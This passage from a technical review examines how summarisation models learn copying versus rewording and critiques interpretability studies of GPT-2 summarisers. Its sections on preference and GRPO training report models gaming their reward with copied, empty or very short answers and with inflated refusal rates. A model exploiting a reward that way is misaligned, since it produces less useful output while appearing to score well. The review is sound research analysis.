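| LoRA rank | Rank 4 to 16 added 1.09 ROUGE-1 points; rank 16 to 64 added 0.21 (Shernazarov and colleagues). | Moderate: three seeds, but one model and one dataset. |
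| Learning rate | Changing the recipe cost one LoRA variant about 1.6 to 5.3 ROUGE-L points (Subedi and colleagues). Ten LoRA methods came within 0.84% of each other once tuned (Lee and colleagues). | Firm for LoRA in general. For summarisation it rests on one small GPT-2 experiment. |
| Amount of data | Going from 64 to 256 examples added 1.5 ROUGE-L points on CNN/DailyMail and nothing on XSum (Subedi and colleagues). | Weak, and limited to very small training sets. |
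| Objective | PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at matched summary lengths, but two 1-billion-parameter runs collapsed (Huang and colleagues). Below 500 million parameters, 3 of 15 configurations gained and none did on news (Haque and colleagues). | Fairly firm at 2.8 billion parameters and above, with a language model as judge. Weak for the smallest models, whose preference data were synthetic. |

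## How summarisation models learn to copy and to rewrite

A summariser that copies whole sentences from an article and one that restates the article in new words can get similar ROUGE scores, so most of the scores in the previous section don't show which of the two a model had learned. Comparing each summary with its source gives a better idea, and repeating the comparison during training shows which habit comes first. Researchers usually look at overlap (how much of the wording comes from the source), novelty (how much does not) and support (whether the source backs up the summary's claims).

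### One story and three summaries

A short news story might read, "The council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday. It acted after engineers found cracks in two of the supports. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £400,000. Buses will use the ring road until the bridge reopens."

The first summary in the table copies two sentences. The second rewrites the story, and the third is the same rewrite with one word wrong.

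| Summary | Words that occur in the story | Adjacent word pairs that are new | Words inside a copied run of five or more | Sentences the story supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £400,000. | 17 of 17 | 0 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| Cracked supports have shut the Mill Road bridge for six weeks. | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
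| Cracked supports have shut the Mill Road bridge for two weeks. | 7 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

The correct rewrite combines facts from three sentences in 11 words and gives the reason for the closure, which the copied summary leaves out. But rewriting can introduce errors. The third summary takes "two" from the sentence about the supports and attaches it to the weeks, yet it scores highest of the three on novelty. Copying carries little of this risk, because the story almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it intact.

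### BART and PEGASUS during fine-tuning

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the first close account of how these quantities change as a summariser trains. They fine-tuned BART-large (roughly 400 million parameters) and PEGASUS-large (roughly 570 million), each of which has one network that processes the article and another that generates the summary. They trained on the datasets CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the part of MediaSum that pairs interviews from the American broadcaster NPR with short summaries. The reference summaries differ most in wording from their articles in XSum and least in CNN/DailyMail.

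The researchers examined each model at ten points in training. At each point, the model summarised 800 held-out articles, and they counted how many one- to four-word sequences in each summary also occurred in its article. They also recorded the probability that the model gave to each token of the human reference, since a model may have partly learned a wording that never appears in its summaries.

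On all three datasets, overlap was high at the first checkpoint and then fell. Goyal and colleagues describe copying as a skill that models acquire very early in fine-tuning, but they also suspect that the initial overlap comes from pretraining. That seems likely, because BART was pretrained to restore damaged text, and most of a restored text is identical to the damaged version. If so, the models learned less about how to copy from fine-tuning than about when to stop copying.

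On XSum, BART's overlap with the source articles matched that of the human summaries after about 10% of training, and PEGASUS's did after about 30%. BART's ROUGE-1 was 41.9 at the 10% mark and rose to 44.7 by the end, so the model matched the dataset's degree of rewording well before it finished improving at the task. On CNN/DailyMail, overlap levelled off after 30% of training for BART and 60% for PEGASUS, far above the level of the human summaries. On MediaSum, BART's overlap kept falling without reaching that level, and ROUGE did not rise as it fell. The early match on XSum is slightly odd, because that dataset requires the largest change from where the models started.

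Goyal and colleagues propose that the explanation is overfitting to easy examples. CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum contain many references that stay close to the article, and XSum has almost none. To test this, they sampled 1,000 training examples and compared the quarter with the most overlap to the quarter with the least. On XSum, BART gave both groups similar probabilities. On the other two datasets, it gave the high-overlap references much higher probabilities.

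The probabilities of the low-overlap references rose steadily, but the summaries stayed extractive. Both can happen if, for instance, training lowers a copied word's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of the reference's new word from 0.1 to 0.35. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 1.05, but a model that always writes its most probable word still copies.

### Factual errors, and dropping tokens from the loss

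Goyal and colleagues found that factual errors mostly increased with training, though they had expected a decline. They measured the errors with a classifier that marks each generated sentence as factual or not. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, the error rate rose as overlap fell. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, overlap dropped suddenly at the 30% mark and errors jumped at the same time. On XSum, errors kept increasing after overlap had levelled off.

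XSum's references probably cause much of this, since around 70% of them contain something that the article does not. In one example, the article reports a suspect package at a politician's offices, and the reference includes the word "Party", which the article doesn't support. BART gave "package" a high probability early on and learned "Party" only later, with less confidence. The error rates come from an automatic classifier, and the researchers reused the one built for CNN/DailyMail on MediaSum, so the trends are more reliable than the levels.

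If copied tokens are easy and invented ones are hard, the loss on each token gives a rough way to tell them apart. Goyal and colleagues trained normally for a few thousand steps and then left some tokens out of the loss. They compared each token's loss with a threshold q, which they updated continually from the last 10,000 tokens:

- To encourage rewording, they kept only tokens with a loss above q. Ordinary training ran for 3,000 steps and the filter for another 5,000, with q at the 20th percentile.
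- To encourage accuracy, they kept only tokens with a loss below q. Ordinary training and the filter each ran for 5,000 steps, with q at the 50th percentile, so about half the tokens dropped out.

Dropping the low-loss tokens brought BART's overlap with the source text on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum close to that of the reference summaries, which ordinary training had never done. A BART model already trained on XSum reworded heavily at first, but a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the new data made it as extractive as the rest.

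Dropping the high-loss tokens lowered the factual error rate on XSum, while overlap and ROUGE stayed about the same. In one reference summary, a rugby player is named Jack Lam and his contract runs until 2018, but the article gives neither his first name nor the year. The filter removed "Jack" and "until 2018". It also removed "two" from "two-year" but kept "year", because "year" is easy to predict after "two". An older version of the method, which drops whole summaries with a high average loss, did not help, probably because three or four wrong words in twenty barely change the average.

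The two filters work against each other, and one of the paper's sample summaries shows how rewording can introduce errors. In a CNN article, Russian aircraft "neared Latvian airspace". The BART model trained to reword wrote that the planes "flew into Latvian airspace", a claim that isn't in the article. The ordinary BART model copied the original clause, so its version was accurate.

### Copying under preference training

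In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to summarise text. They trained a reward model on the choices of paid labellers, who picked the best of four summaries, and then ran PPO with a KL penalty. With 60,000 labels and no example summaries, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit TL;DR posts and 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail. When they fine-tuned the model on example summaries before the same preference training, the rates were 6% and 30%.

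The researchers then read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Training | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Example summaries only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Example summaries, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

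With 30 texts per cell, the difference between 8 and 11 means little, but the difference between 11 and 26 is hard to attribute to chance. The less extractive models often made false statements by swapping names or merging sentences. Copying avoided those mistakes without requiring the model to get better at checking what it wrote.

The researchers instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Their first explanation is that the original model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so it was rewarded for copying. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Their second explanation is that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since spotting a copied sentence takes less time than checking a paraphrase. If so, the reward model learned the shortcut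 from them. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's output, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

The preference-only model copied selectively in at least one respect. It began its summary with the article's first three words in 77.6% of CNN/DailyMail cases, but in only 1.4% of cases where the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The pretrained model also tended to skip such openings, copying them 1.0% of the time against 10.4% for articles overall. Ziegler and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the reward model had learned to do anything beyond rewarding copying.

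Copying also came first when the reward didn't come from people. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained the smallest GPT-2 without any example summaries. They blanked out the 15 most distinctive words in each article, and a second model tried to fill them in using the summary. The reward was how much the summary improved the second model's guesses, plus a score for fluent English. In a ten-day run that produced ten-word summaries, GPT-2 spent about the first two days learning to copy passages, which scored well on both measures. It then learned to write summaries that helped the second model fill in more of the missing words, while fluency stayed roughly constant.

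The finished model for longer summaries copied in runs of 7.8 words on average, against 4.2 in human summaries and 25.2 in an earlier supervised system built to copy. Laban judged 24% of its summaries inaccurate, compared with 11% for that system. Longer copying went with greater accuracy only loosely, though, because another supervised system copied in runs of 14.8 words and was inaccurate 31% of the time. Training also had to penalise the use of a fixed template. At one stage the model wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled in names from the article that often didn't fit.

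### A reward for supported sentences

Newer training methods often replace human labellers with a checker, a model that classifies whether a source supports each sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that using the checker's output as a reward also favours copying. They trained models to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages, a task that resembles summarisation because the model must restate a source. The four instruction-tuned models had 3, 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters, all larger than the summarisers described above.

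The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the acceptance rate for copied sentences and s_a the rate for sentences the model wrote itself, then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. At those rates, the average reward is 0.847 for an answer with no copying, 0.903 for a half-copied one and 0.958 for a fully copied one. Copying therefore raises the reward without making the model any more reliable at writing its own sentences. The checker alone does not explain the gap, since human labellers found errors in 12.2% of original sentences and 1.9% of copied ones in a separate collection of answers.

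GRPO can't separate the two kinds of sentence, because it gives every token in an answer the same weight. In an example from Pham and colleagues, one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The other has two good original sentences and one unsupported one, and gets 2/3. The group's mean reward is 5/6 and its standard deviation is 1/6, so every token of the first answer gets a weight of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. Training therefore reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two good original ones. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

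The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter model on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a KL penalty | Copy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
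| Copied words | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |
| Expected facts found in answer | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

Under plain GRPO, the model nearly maximised the reward with short copied answers, and 81% of its answers contained no original sentences. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. The copy penalty was just large enough that a copied sentence earned no more reward than an original one. It sharply reduced copying, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the questions.

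Different models learned different shortcuts. Plain GRPO trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to write empty sentences such as "A film was made.", which earned a reward of 99.8 while almost none of the expected facts appeared. Despite the KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's copied share rose from 40.3% to 49.4% on average over five question sets.

Pham and colleagues propose rewarding only sentences that are original, supported and not empty, and comparing individual sentences instead of whole answers. On the 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the copied share to 24.5% and the error rate of original sentences from 24.9% to 16.1%. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the median gain in supported original sentences per answer was 46%. The test for copying detects only shared runs of words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. Each competing method had only one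 training run.

### What outputs can show about importance

The order in which a model picks up copying, rewording and invention shows which strategies are easy to learn and which ones a reward favours. It doesn't show whether the model represents what is important in a text. Copying the opening of a news article, for instance, requires only information about position. On CNN/DailyMail, Ziegler and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 40.4 from the first three sentences alone and 39.5 from their supervised model. A drop in copying could come from new phrase habits or from an internal change, such as one involving the direction for following a given text that researchers have found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from inside the model, for example about attention heads that select content.

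A model's outputs can still show what it tends to keep when space is short. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests thirteen models this way, and the smallest open ones have 7 billion parameters. Each model summarised the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a sensible summariser drops the least important material first. The documents were medical trial abstracts, related-work sections from language-technology papers, discussion sections from astrophysics papers and meeting transcripts.

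The researchers then generated questions that most documents of a given type answer, such as which condition a trial treated. For each question, they took the answer from the full document, split it into separate claims, and measured the fraction that the summary supported. If a summary supports two of an answer's five claims, the question scores 0.4. A question that scores well even in 10-word summaries concerns information the model prioritises.

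The models prioritised topics in a clear order. For medical trials, even the shortest summaries included the focus of the study and the condition treated, while statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic occurred did not determine its priority. Only 26% of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently.

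Repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical rankings, with an average correlation of 0.98. The researchers take this as a sign of a stable underlying notion of salience. But in their own baseline, summaries made by picking content at random reached 0.92, which weakens the point. The scores are averages over many documents, and some questions are probably easier to answer than others from almost any selection of text. A model with no particular notion of importance could therefore also produce stable rankings.

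Rankings derived from the summaries also correlated only weakly with experts' ratings, at 0.24 on average compared with 0.22 for a random baseline. The experts agreed only modestly with one another, though, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.60 depending on the type of document. When asked directly which questions mattered, the models gave a different ranking, which correlated with the one from their summaries at 0.33. All three physicians in the study gave the statistical results of a trial the top rating of 5. The models rated them 4.0 when asked, but their summaries implied a rating of only 2.5.

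## Inside a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained to summarise news

A summary doesn't show how a model chose what to keep, so the next step is to compare the model's internals before and after it learned to summarise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) makes this comparison for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

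The training data were 287,113 CNN/DailyMail articles averaging about 766 words, with highlights averaging about 53. Mishra cut articles at 1,024 tokens and summaries at 128, joined each pair with "TL;DR:", and updated all the weights at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in batches of 32, for up to ten passes over the data. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, article and summary together, and Mishra does not explain how the longest articles left room for a summary. Mishra also trained a second model on the same task with LoRA, then compared the attention weights and activations of the base and fine-tuned models on test articles.

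### Attention entropy and KL divergence

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights over the tokens so far:

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i. The entropy is 0 when the head puts all its weight on one token, and it is highest when every token gets the same weight. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned head's weights Q have moved from the base head's weights P:

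KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical. The PPO penalty in the earlier sections is the same kind of measure, applied to next-token probabilities.

Suppose the text is "The bridge is unsafe" and the base head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25. The table shows two ways fine-tuning might change the head.

| Head | The | bridge | is | unsafe | Entropy | KL from base |
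|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, focused on "unsafe" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, focused on "The" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

With natural logarithms, the base entropy is log 4, or 1.39. The entropy of either fine-tuned head is 0.7 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.94. The KL divergence is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.7) + 3 × 0.25 × log(0.25/0.1), which is −0.26 + 0.69, or 0.43.

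Neither entropy nor KL divergence depends on whether the token a head favours matters to the story. Both measures give the same values for a head that focuses on "unsafe", which may be picking out content, as for one that focuses on "The", which surely isn't. KL divergence does detect a shift that entropy misses. If a head moved its focus from "The" to "unsafe", its entropy would not change, but the KL divergence would be 1.17.

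Both measures also depend on the text. In Mishra's published procedure, each model writes a summary of every test article before the code extracts its attention weights. The summaries will usually differ, and Mishra does not specify which positions the comparison included. If it included the summaries, some of the measured difference came from their wording rather than the models' weights.

### What changed in the model

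After fine-tuning, about 89 of the 144 attention heads (62%) had lower entropy, with the largest drop, 0.47, in head 11 of layer 4. Heads (6,8) and (10,5) had the highest KL divergences, 0.85 and 0.78. Two heads in layer 2 became 12.5% more active on important content, and head 9 in layer 5 attended more to the opening sentences of paragraphs. About 12% of the neurons in layer 5 changed substantially, including neuron 304, which went from strongly positive to strongly negative. Mishra concluded from these changes that GPT-2 has a "summarization circuit" located mainly in layers 2, 3 and 5.

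The narrowing of attention is probably real, because 89 heads narrowed, an unusual result if each head were equally likely to move either way, when about 72 would be expected. But a drop of 0.001 counts the same as a drop of 0.47, and more than a third of the heads moved the other way. Mishra interprets the narrowing as a sign that the model learned to pick out important information. Testing that would require a comparison model, such as a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles without summaries, because training on news text alone might narrow the heads just as much.

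The finding that head 9 attends to paragraph openings is more specific, and it would make sense for news, where a paragraph's main point tends to come first. However, Mishra normalised whitespace when preparing the text, which commonly removes line breaks, so it is unclear how the model could detect where a paragraph began.

The sign change in neuron 304 is hard to interpret. GPT-2 passes its MLP neurons through an activation function whose output never falls below about −0.17, so a strongly negative value must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the neuron before that function or from one of the 768 entries in the layer's output vector. A single entry of that vector may not represent anything by itself, and its sign matters only through its effect on later layers. Mishra did not ablate neurons systematically, so there is no evidence of how removing neuron 304 would affect the summaries.

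The location of the circuit is also uncertain. In the abstract, the middle layers that changed most are "particularly 2, 3, and 5". In the results and conclusions they are layers 5 to 8, and only layer 5 is in both lists. In the usual notation, which gives the layer first, the two heads with the highest KL divergence are in layers 6 and 10, outside the circuit. (Read the other way round, one of them would be in layer 5.)

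The scores for layers aren't consistent with the scores for heads either. The highest KL value for any layer is 0.024, in layer 2. If a layer's value were the average over its 12 heads, head (6,8), with a score of 0.85, would alone bring layer 6 to at least 0.07. Mishra must have calculated the two differently, and the method affects which layers seem to have changed most.

### The targeted LoRA test

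Mishra tested the circuit with a second round of training, freezing GPT-2 and training rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and value projections of layers 2, 3 and 5. If these layers account for most of the model's summarising, adapting them alone should be nearly enough. The table gives scores on a 0-to-100 scale, so 18.2 corresponds to 0.182 in the paper.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
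| Base model, no training | 13.7 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Standard LoRA | 14.8 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| LoRA on layers 2, 3 and 5 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.6 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

The targeted adapter beat standard LoRA by 3.4 points on ROUGE-1 and came within 0.4 of full fine-tuning. It also converged after six passes over the data instead of ten and had 75% fewer trainable parameters.

Standard LoRA was a weak baseline, scoring lower on ROUGE-2 than the model before fine-tuning. It adapts all 12 layers, including layers 2, 3 and 5, so a well-trained standard adapter should do at least about as well as a targeted one. The standard run had probably hardly learned the task. It stopped after ten passes, the maximum the configuration allowed, so it may still have been improving. The listed learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is also low for LoRA, at a tenth of the rate that Shernazarov and colleagues chose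 by search for Flan-T5.

The targeted run used a different recipe, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates per pass, so if the standard run followed the listed configuration, six passes of targeted training made 20% more updates than ten passes of standard training. The learning rate was also two thirds higher, so in total the targeted adapter could move about twice as far during training. That could account for the whole gap, since changing the learning rate alone had effects of similar size on GPT-2 in the recipe experiments described earlier.

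Adapting any three of 12 layers saves 75% of the adapter parameters, so the saving is not evidence for the circuit either. The absolute numbers also look wrong. At rank 8, an adapter on one 768 by 768 projection has 12,288 weights, so query and value together need 24,576 per layer. Three layers would have 73,728 and 12 layers 294,912, but Mishra reports 31,000 and 124,000. GPT-2's standard code combines the query, key and value projections in one 768 by 2,304 matrix, but a rank-8 adapter on that matrix also has 24,576 weights, and no whole-number rank would give 31,000 with either layout.

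All four models also score low. Ziegler and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 40.4 on this dataset by taking the first three sentences of each article, more than twice the score of Mishra's best model. A GPT-2 of the same width that Subedi and colleagues trained on only 64 examples reached a ROUGE-L of 21.2, compared with 12.3 here after training on the full dataset. Scores from different test sets and evaluation code are not strictly comparable, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. Mishra's findings about the model's internals therefore describe a model that summarised poorly.

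A fairer test would compare adapters on layers 2, 3 and 5 with adapters on several randomly chosen sets of three layers and on all 12, using the same recipe and a few seeds each. If layers 2, 3 and 5 still did best, they would be a good place to adapt, but the result wouldn't show where the computation happens, because an adapter in an early layer can improve summaries by changing what later layers receive. Mishra acknowledges that limited computing resources ruled out causal tracing and that the LoRA test validates the circuit only indirectly. Some researchers choose the layers for LoRA by path patching, a causal test, instead of by the size of a change.

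### Removing and masking heads in summarisers

Older experiments give another reason for caution about heads that seem to specialise. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) studied a transformer trained from scratch on CNN/DailyMail, with four layers to process the article and four to write the summary. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 38.76. Some of its heads had interpretable specialisms: one concentrated on place names, several mostly attended to neighbouring words, and some gave named entities about 30% of their attention, although these make up only 10% of an article's tokens.

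Baan and colleagues then switched off one head at a time and scored 1,000 summaries. No single head made a significant difference to ROUGE-1, except one trained explicitly to copy words. When they added a penalty that encouraged the model to shut down heads during training, it shut down 34 of 64, and ROUGE-1 was still 38.67. Those 34 included the place-name head but none of the heads that tracked relative position. A second model that differed only in its random seed never developed a place-name head.

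This doesn't prove that the heads did nothing, because other heads may have compensated and the pruned model could adapt during retraining. Removing any one of six heads from the pruned model did cause a significant drop in performance, so redundancy had probably hidden some of the effects. Still, a head can have a recognisable specialism that the summaries barely depend on, so its importance can't be reliably inferred from its attention pattern.

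In another experiment, Baan and colleagues replaced the function that produces attention weights with one that can set them to exactly zero, and 97% of the weights in the article-processing layers became zero. This made attention far more focused, and so lower in entropy, but the summaries scored no better, with a ROUGE-1 of 38.73.

An intervention that improves the output is harder to dismiss as general damage. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) changed how a fine-tuned BART attended to the article while it wrote. They trained a separate model to tag the important words in the article. For every other word, they added −∞ to the attention scores of selected heads, which sets the attention weight to zero. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/DailyMail and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. On XSum,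 whose summaries copy less from the article, ROUGE-2 hardly changed. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the masked version more informative in 36.0% of their ratings and the ordinary one in 19.3%, though they did not agree very often.

Masking helped most in the top layers, whose heads mostly attended to words that BART was about to copy. Heads in the bottom layers generally attended to important words that BART was not using at that moment, and often to the first word of the article. So attention in the upper layers influences what ends up in a summary. But the separate tagger judged which words were important, so the experiment doesn't show that BART had made that judgement itself.

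Ablation can also find heads that affect summaries without being specific to summarising. In *Focusing on Language* (2025), researchers disabled about 5% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B and about 1% in an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing heads that were important in every language they tested. BERTScore for multilingual summaries fell by an average of 19.2 points in the Llama model and 12.3 in the larger one, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. With the important heads disabled, the models sometimes wrote repetitive or nonsensical text, so these heads seem to support writing in general. They meet the first section's test of necessity but not its test of specificity.

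The results also depend heavily on how researchers rank the heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares rankings on a task that requires finding information in a long text without matching its wording. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, ablating the five heads that contributed most to the output lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.321. When the top five came from a ranking based on matching tokens, the score was 0.406. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) warns that attention patterns may not reveal a model's causal mechanism, and uses patching to locate heads instead. Mishra ranks heads by changes in their attention patterns, which are a less direct measure of their effect on the output.

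### Sentiment gathered at commas and names

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, give much stronger evidence for an internal abstraction, though in pretrained models without fine-tuning. They found that a model often collects the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token after it, such as a comma or a name, and that later attention heads read it from there. They call this the "summarization motif", a term unrelated to writing summaries.

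In their simplest case, Tigges and colleagues used a GPT-2 of the same size as Mishra's. The prompt was a short film review with one adjective and one verb, both positive or both negative, and the model had to complete a verdict on the movie. They made pairs of reviews that differed only in sentiment and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right kind of word minus its score for the wrong kind. With path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, they identified nine heads. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 7 collected sentiment from the adjective and the verb and added it at the second "movie" token. Head 5 in layer 8 and head 2 in layer 9 used the sentiment information at that token. Patching this route changed the logit difference by 7% and 4% for the two layer 7 heads. These effects are small, but patching at other token positions had no comparable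 effect.

The clearest experiment used Pythia-2.8B and a short story. One person hates parties and avoids them, another loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends just before a word for how one of them feels. The model should favour "nervous" or "excited" depending on whose feelings the prompt asks about. The patching took three steps:

1. The researchers ran the story and recorded the value vectors, which are what attention heads pass on from each position.
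2. They ran a second version with the two preferences swapped, so that the right answer changed.
3. They inserted the recorded values into the second run at chosen positions only. They also froze the attention weights, so the model could not simply look away from the altered tokens.

| Positions with replaced values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole preference phrases, including their commas | −75% |
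| The words before the commas only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas had about as much effect as the words that expressed the preference. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have put it there. In a version with full stops, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference and measured the effect of patching the full stops relative to that of patching the phrases. This ratio rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 0.92 with 18 extra tokens and 1.15 with 22. Storing sentiment in punctuation might help a model retain an early point in a long article, although the experiment did not go beyond a few sentences.

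To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B already classified correctly. When they removed the sentiment direction from the activations at every token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing gives 50%). Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024), the published version of the work, also reports the 82% result. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The commas account for nearly half of the effect on accuracy but only about a quarter of the effect on logit difference (18% out of 71%).

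Punctuation may store information about more than sentiment. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's activations at a single token. Articles, prepositions and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns and adjectives the worst. Deleting punctuation from the input lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on questions about long texts from 42.0% to 37.7%, and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 36.6% to 33.3%. However, the reconstructions show only that the information is available, and text without punctuation is unusual, so it might be harder to read for other reasons.

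This matters for the GPT-2 summariser because the gathering step exists before fine-tuning. Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning finds only what changed. If a summariser picked its main point using heads that already read from full stops in the base model, those heads would have a KL divergence near 0 and Mishra's method would miss them.

### Testing for an abstraction of importance

Mishra's study establishes fairly little about importance. Fine-tuning changed GPT-2's attention unevenly, with more heads narrowing than widening, and in one run a small adapter on three layers scored almost as well as full fine-tuning. But Mishra did not train a probe for importance, test a direction across different stories, or intervene on the activations to see whether the summaries would change. The sentiment work did all of these for sentiment, and the same approach could work for importance.

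A researcher could write pairs of short articles that open with identical sentences about two events, say a bridge closure and a school fair. The rest of one article would develop the closure and the rest of the other would develop the fair, so a competent summariser should lead with a different event in each. The researcher could then measure the model's score for "bridge" minus its score for "school" at the first point where the summary has to name an event. *Translation Heads* (2026) used contrasting prompts in a similar way to find the heads behind translation, with separate contrasts for choosing the target language and for preserving the meaning.

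The next step would be to patch one head at a time from the bridge article into the fair article. *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of models that grade summaries, gives a formula for the result:

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

Here X_clean would be the score difference on the bridge article, X_corrupt the difference on the fair article, and X_patched the difference on the fair article after patching. If these were 2, −1 and 0.5, the effect would be 1.5/3, or 0.5, meaning that patching the head restored half of the preference for the bridge. Testing all 144 heads on 200 pairs would take 28,800 runs, about 1% of the number of articles the model processes in ten passes over the training data, so the test should be feasible even with limited computing resources.

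A positive result might only mean that the head carries the word "bridge". Controls like those in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) could test this. Its researchers patched from a prompt that followed the same rule with different tokens, reasoning that any effect that survived must be independent of the particular tokens. They also patched an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. For summaries, the donor could be an article about a strike and a concert that mentions the strike first and gives more detail about it. If patching from this article made the model lead with the bridge, the head would have carried something more general than a word, such as that the first of the two events is the main one. That would be good evidence for an abstraction of importance.

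Running the same test on the base model would show whether fine-tuning created the abstraction or only made more use of it. The test covers a single word, but a researcher could extend it to later words by giving the model the beginning of a summary and patching at the next word, much as the translation study did with partly finished translations.

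## Toy models whose inner workings are known before fine-tuning

Nobody knows in advance how GPT-2 summarises an article, so Mishra had no known mechanism to check the proposed circuit against. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a model whose mechanism, or at least whose set of skills, they built in themselves. After fine-tuning, they can compare what a probe or an attention map seems to show with what they already know about the model.

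Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took this approach with two kinds of tiny transformer in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities, deletes old ones, or only changes how the model uses the ones it already has.

### A compiled model and a trained one

The first kind of model needs no training, because a software library called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The main program counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the resulting model has three layers with one attention head each. Its attention map reflects the program, since the tokens attend only to a's. A second program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, by alphabetical order. Its model sorts the letters in the first layer and reads off the fifth-largest in the third.

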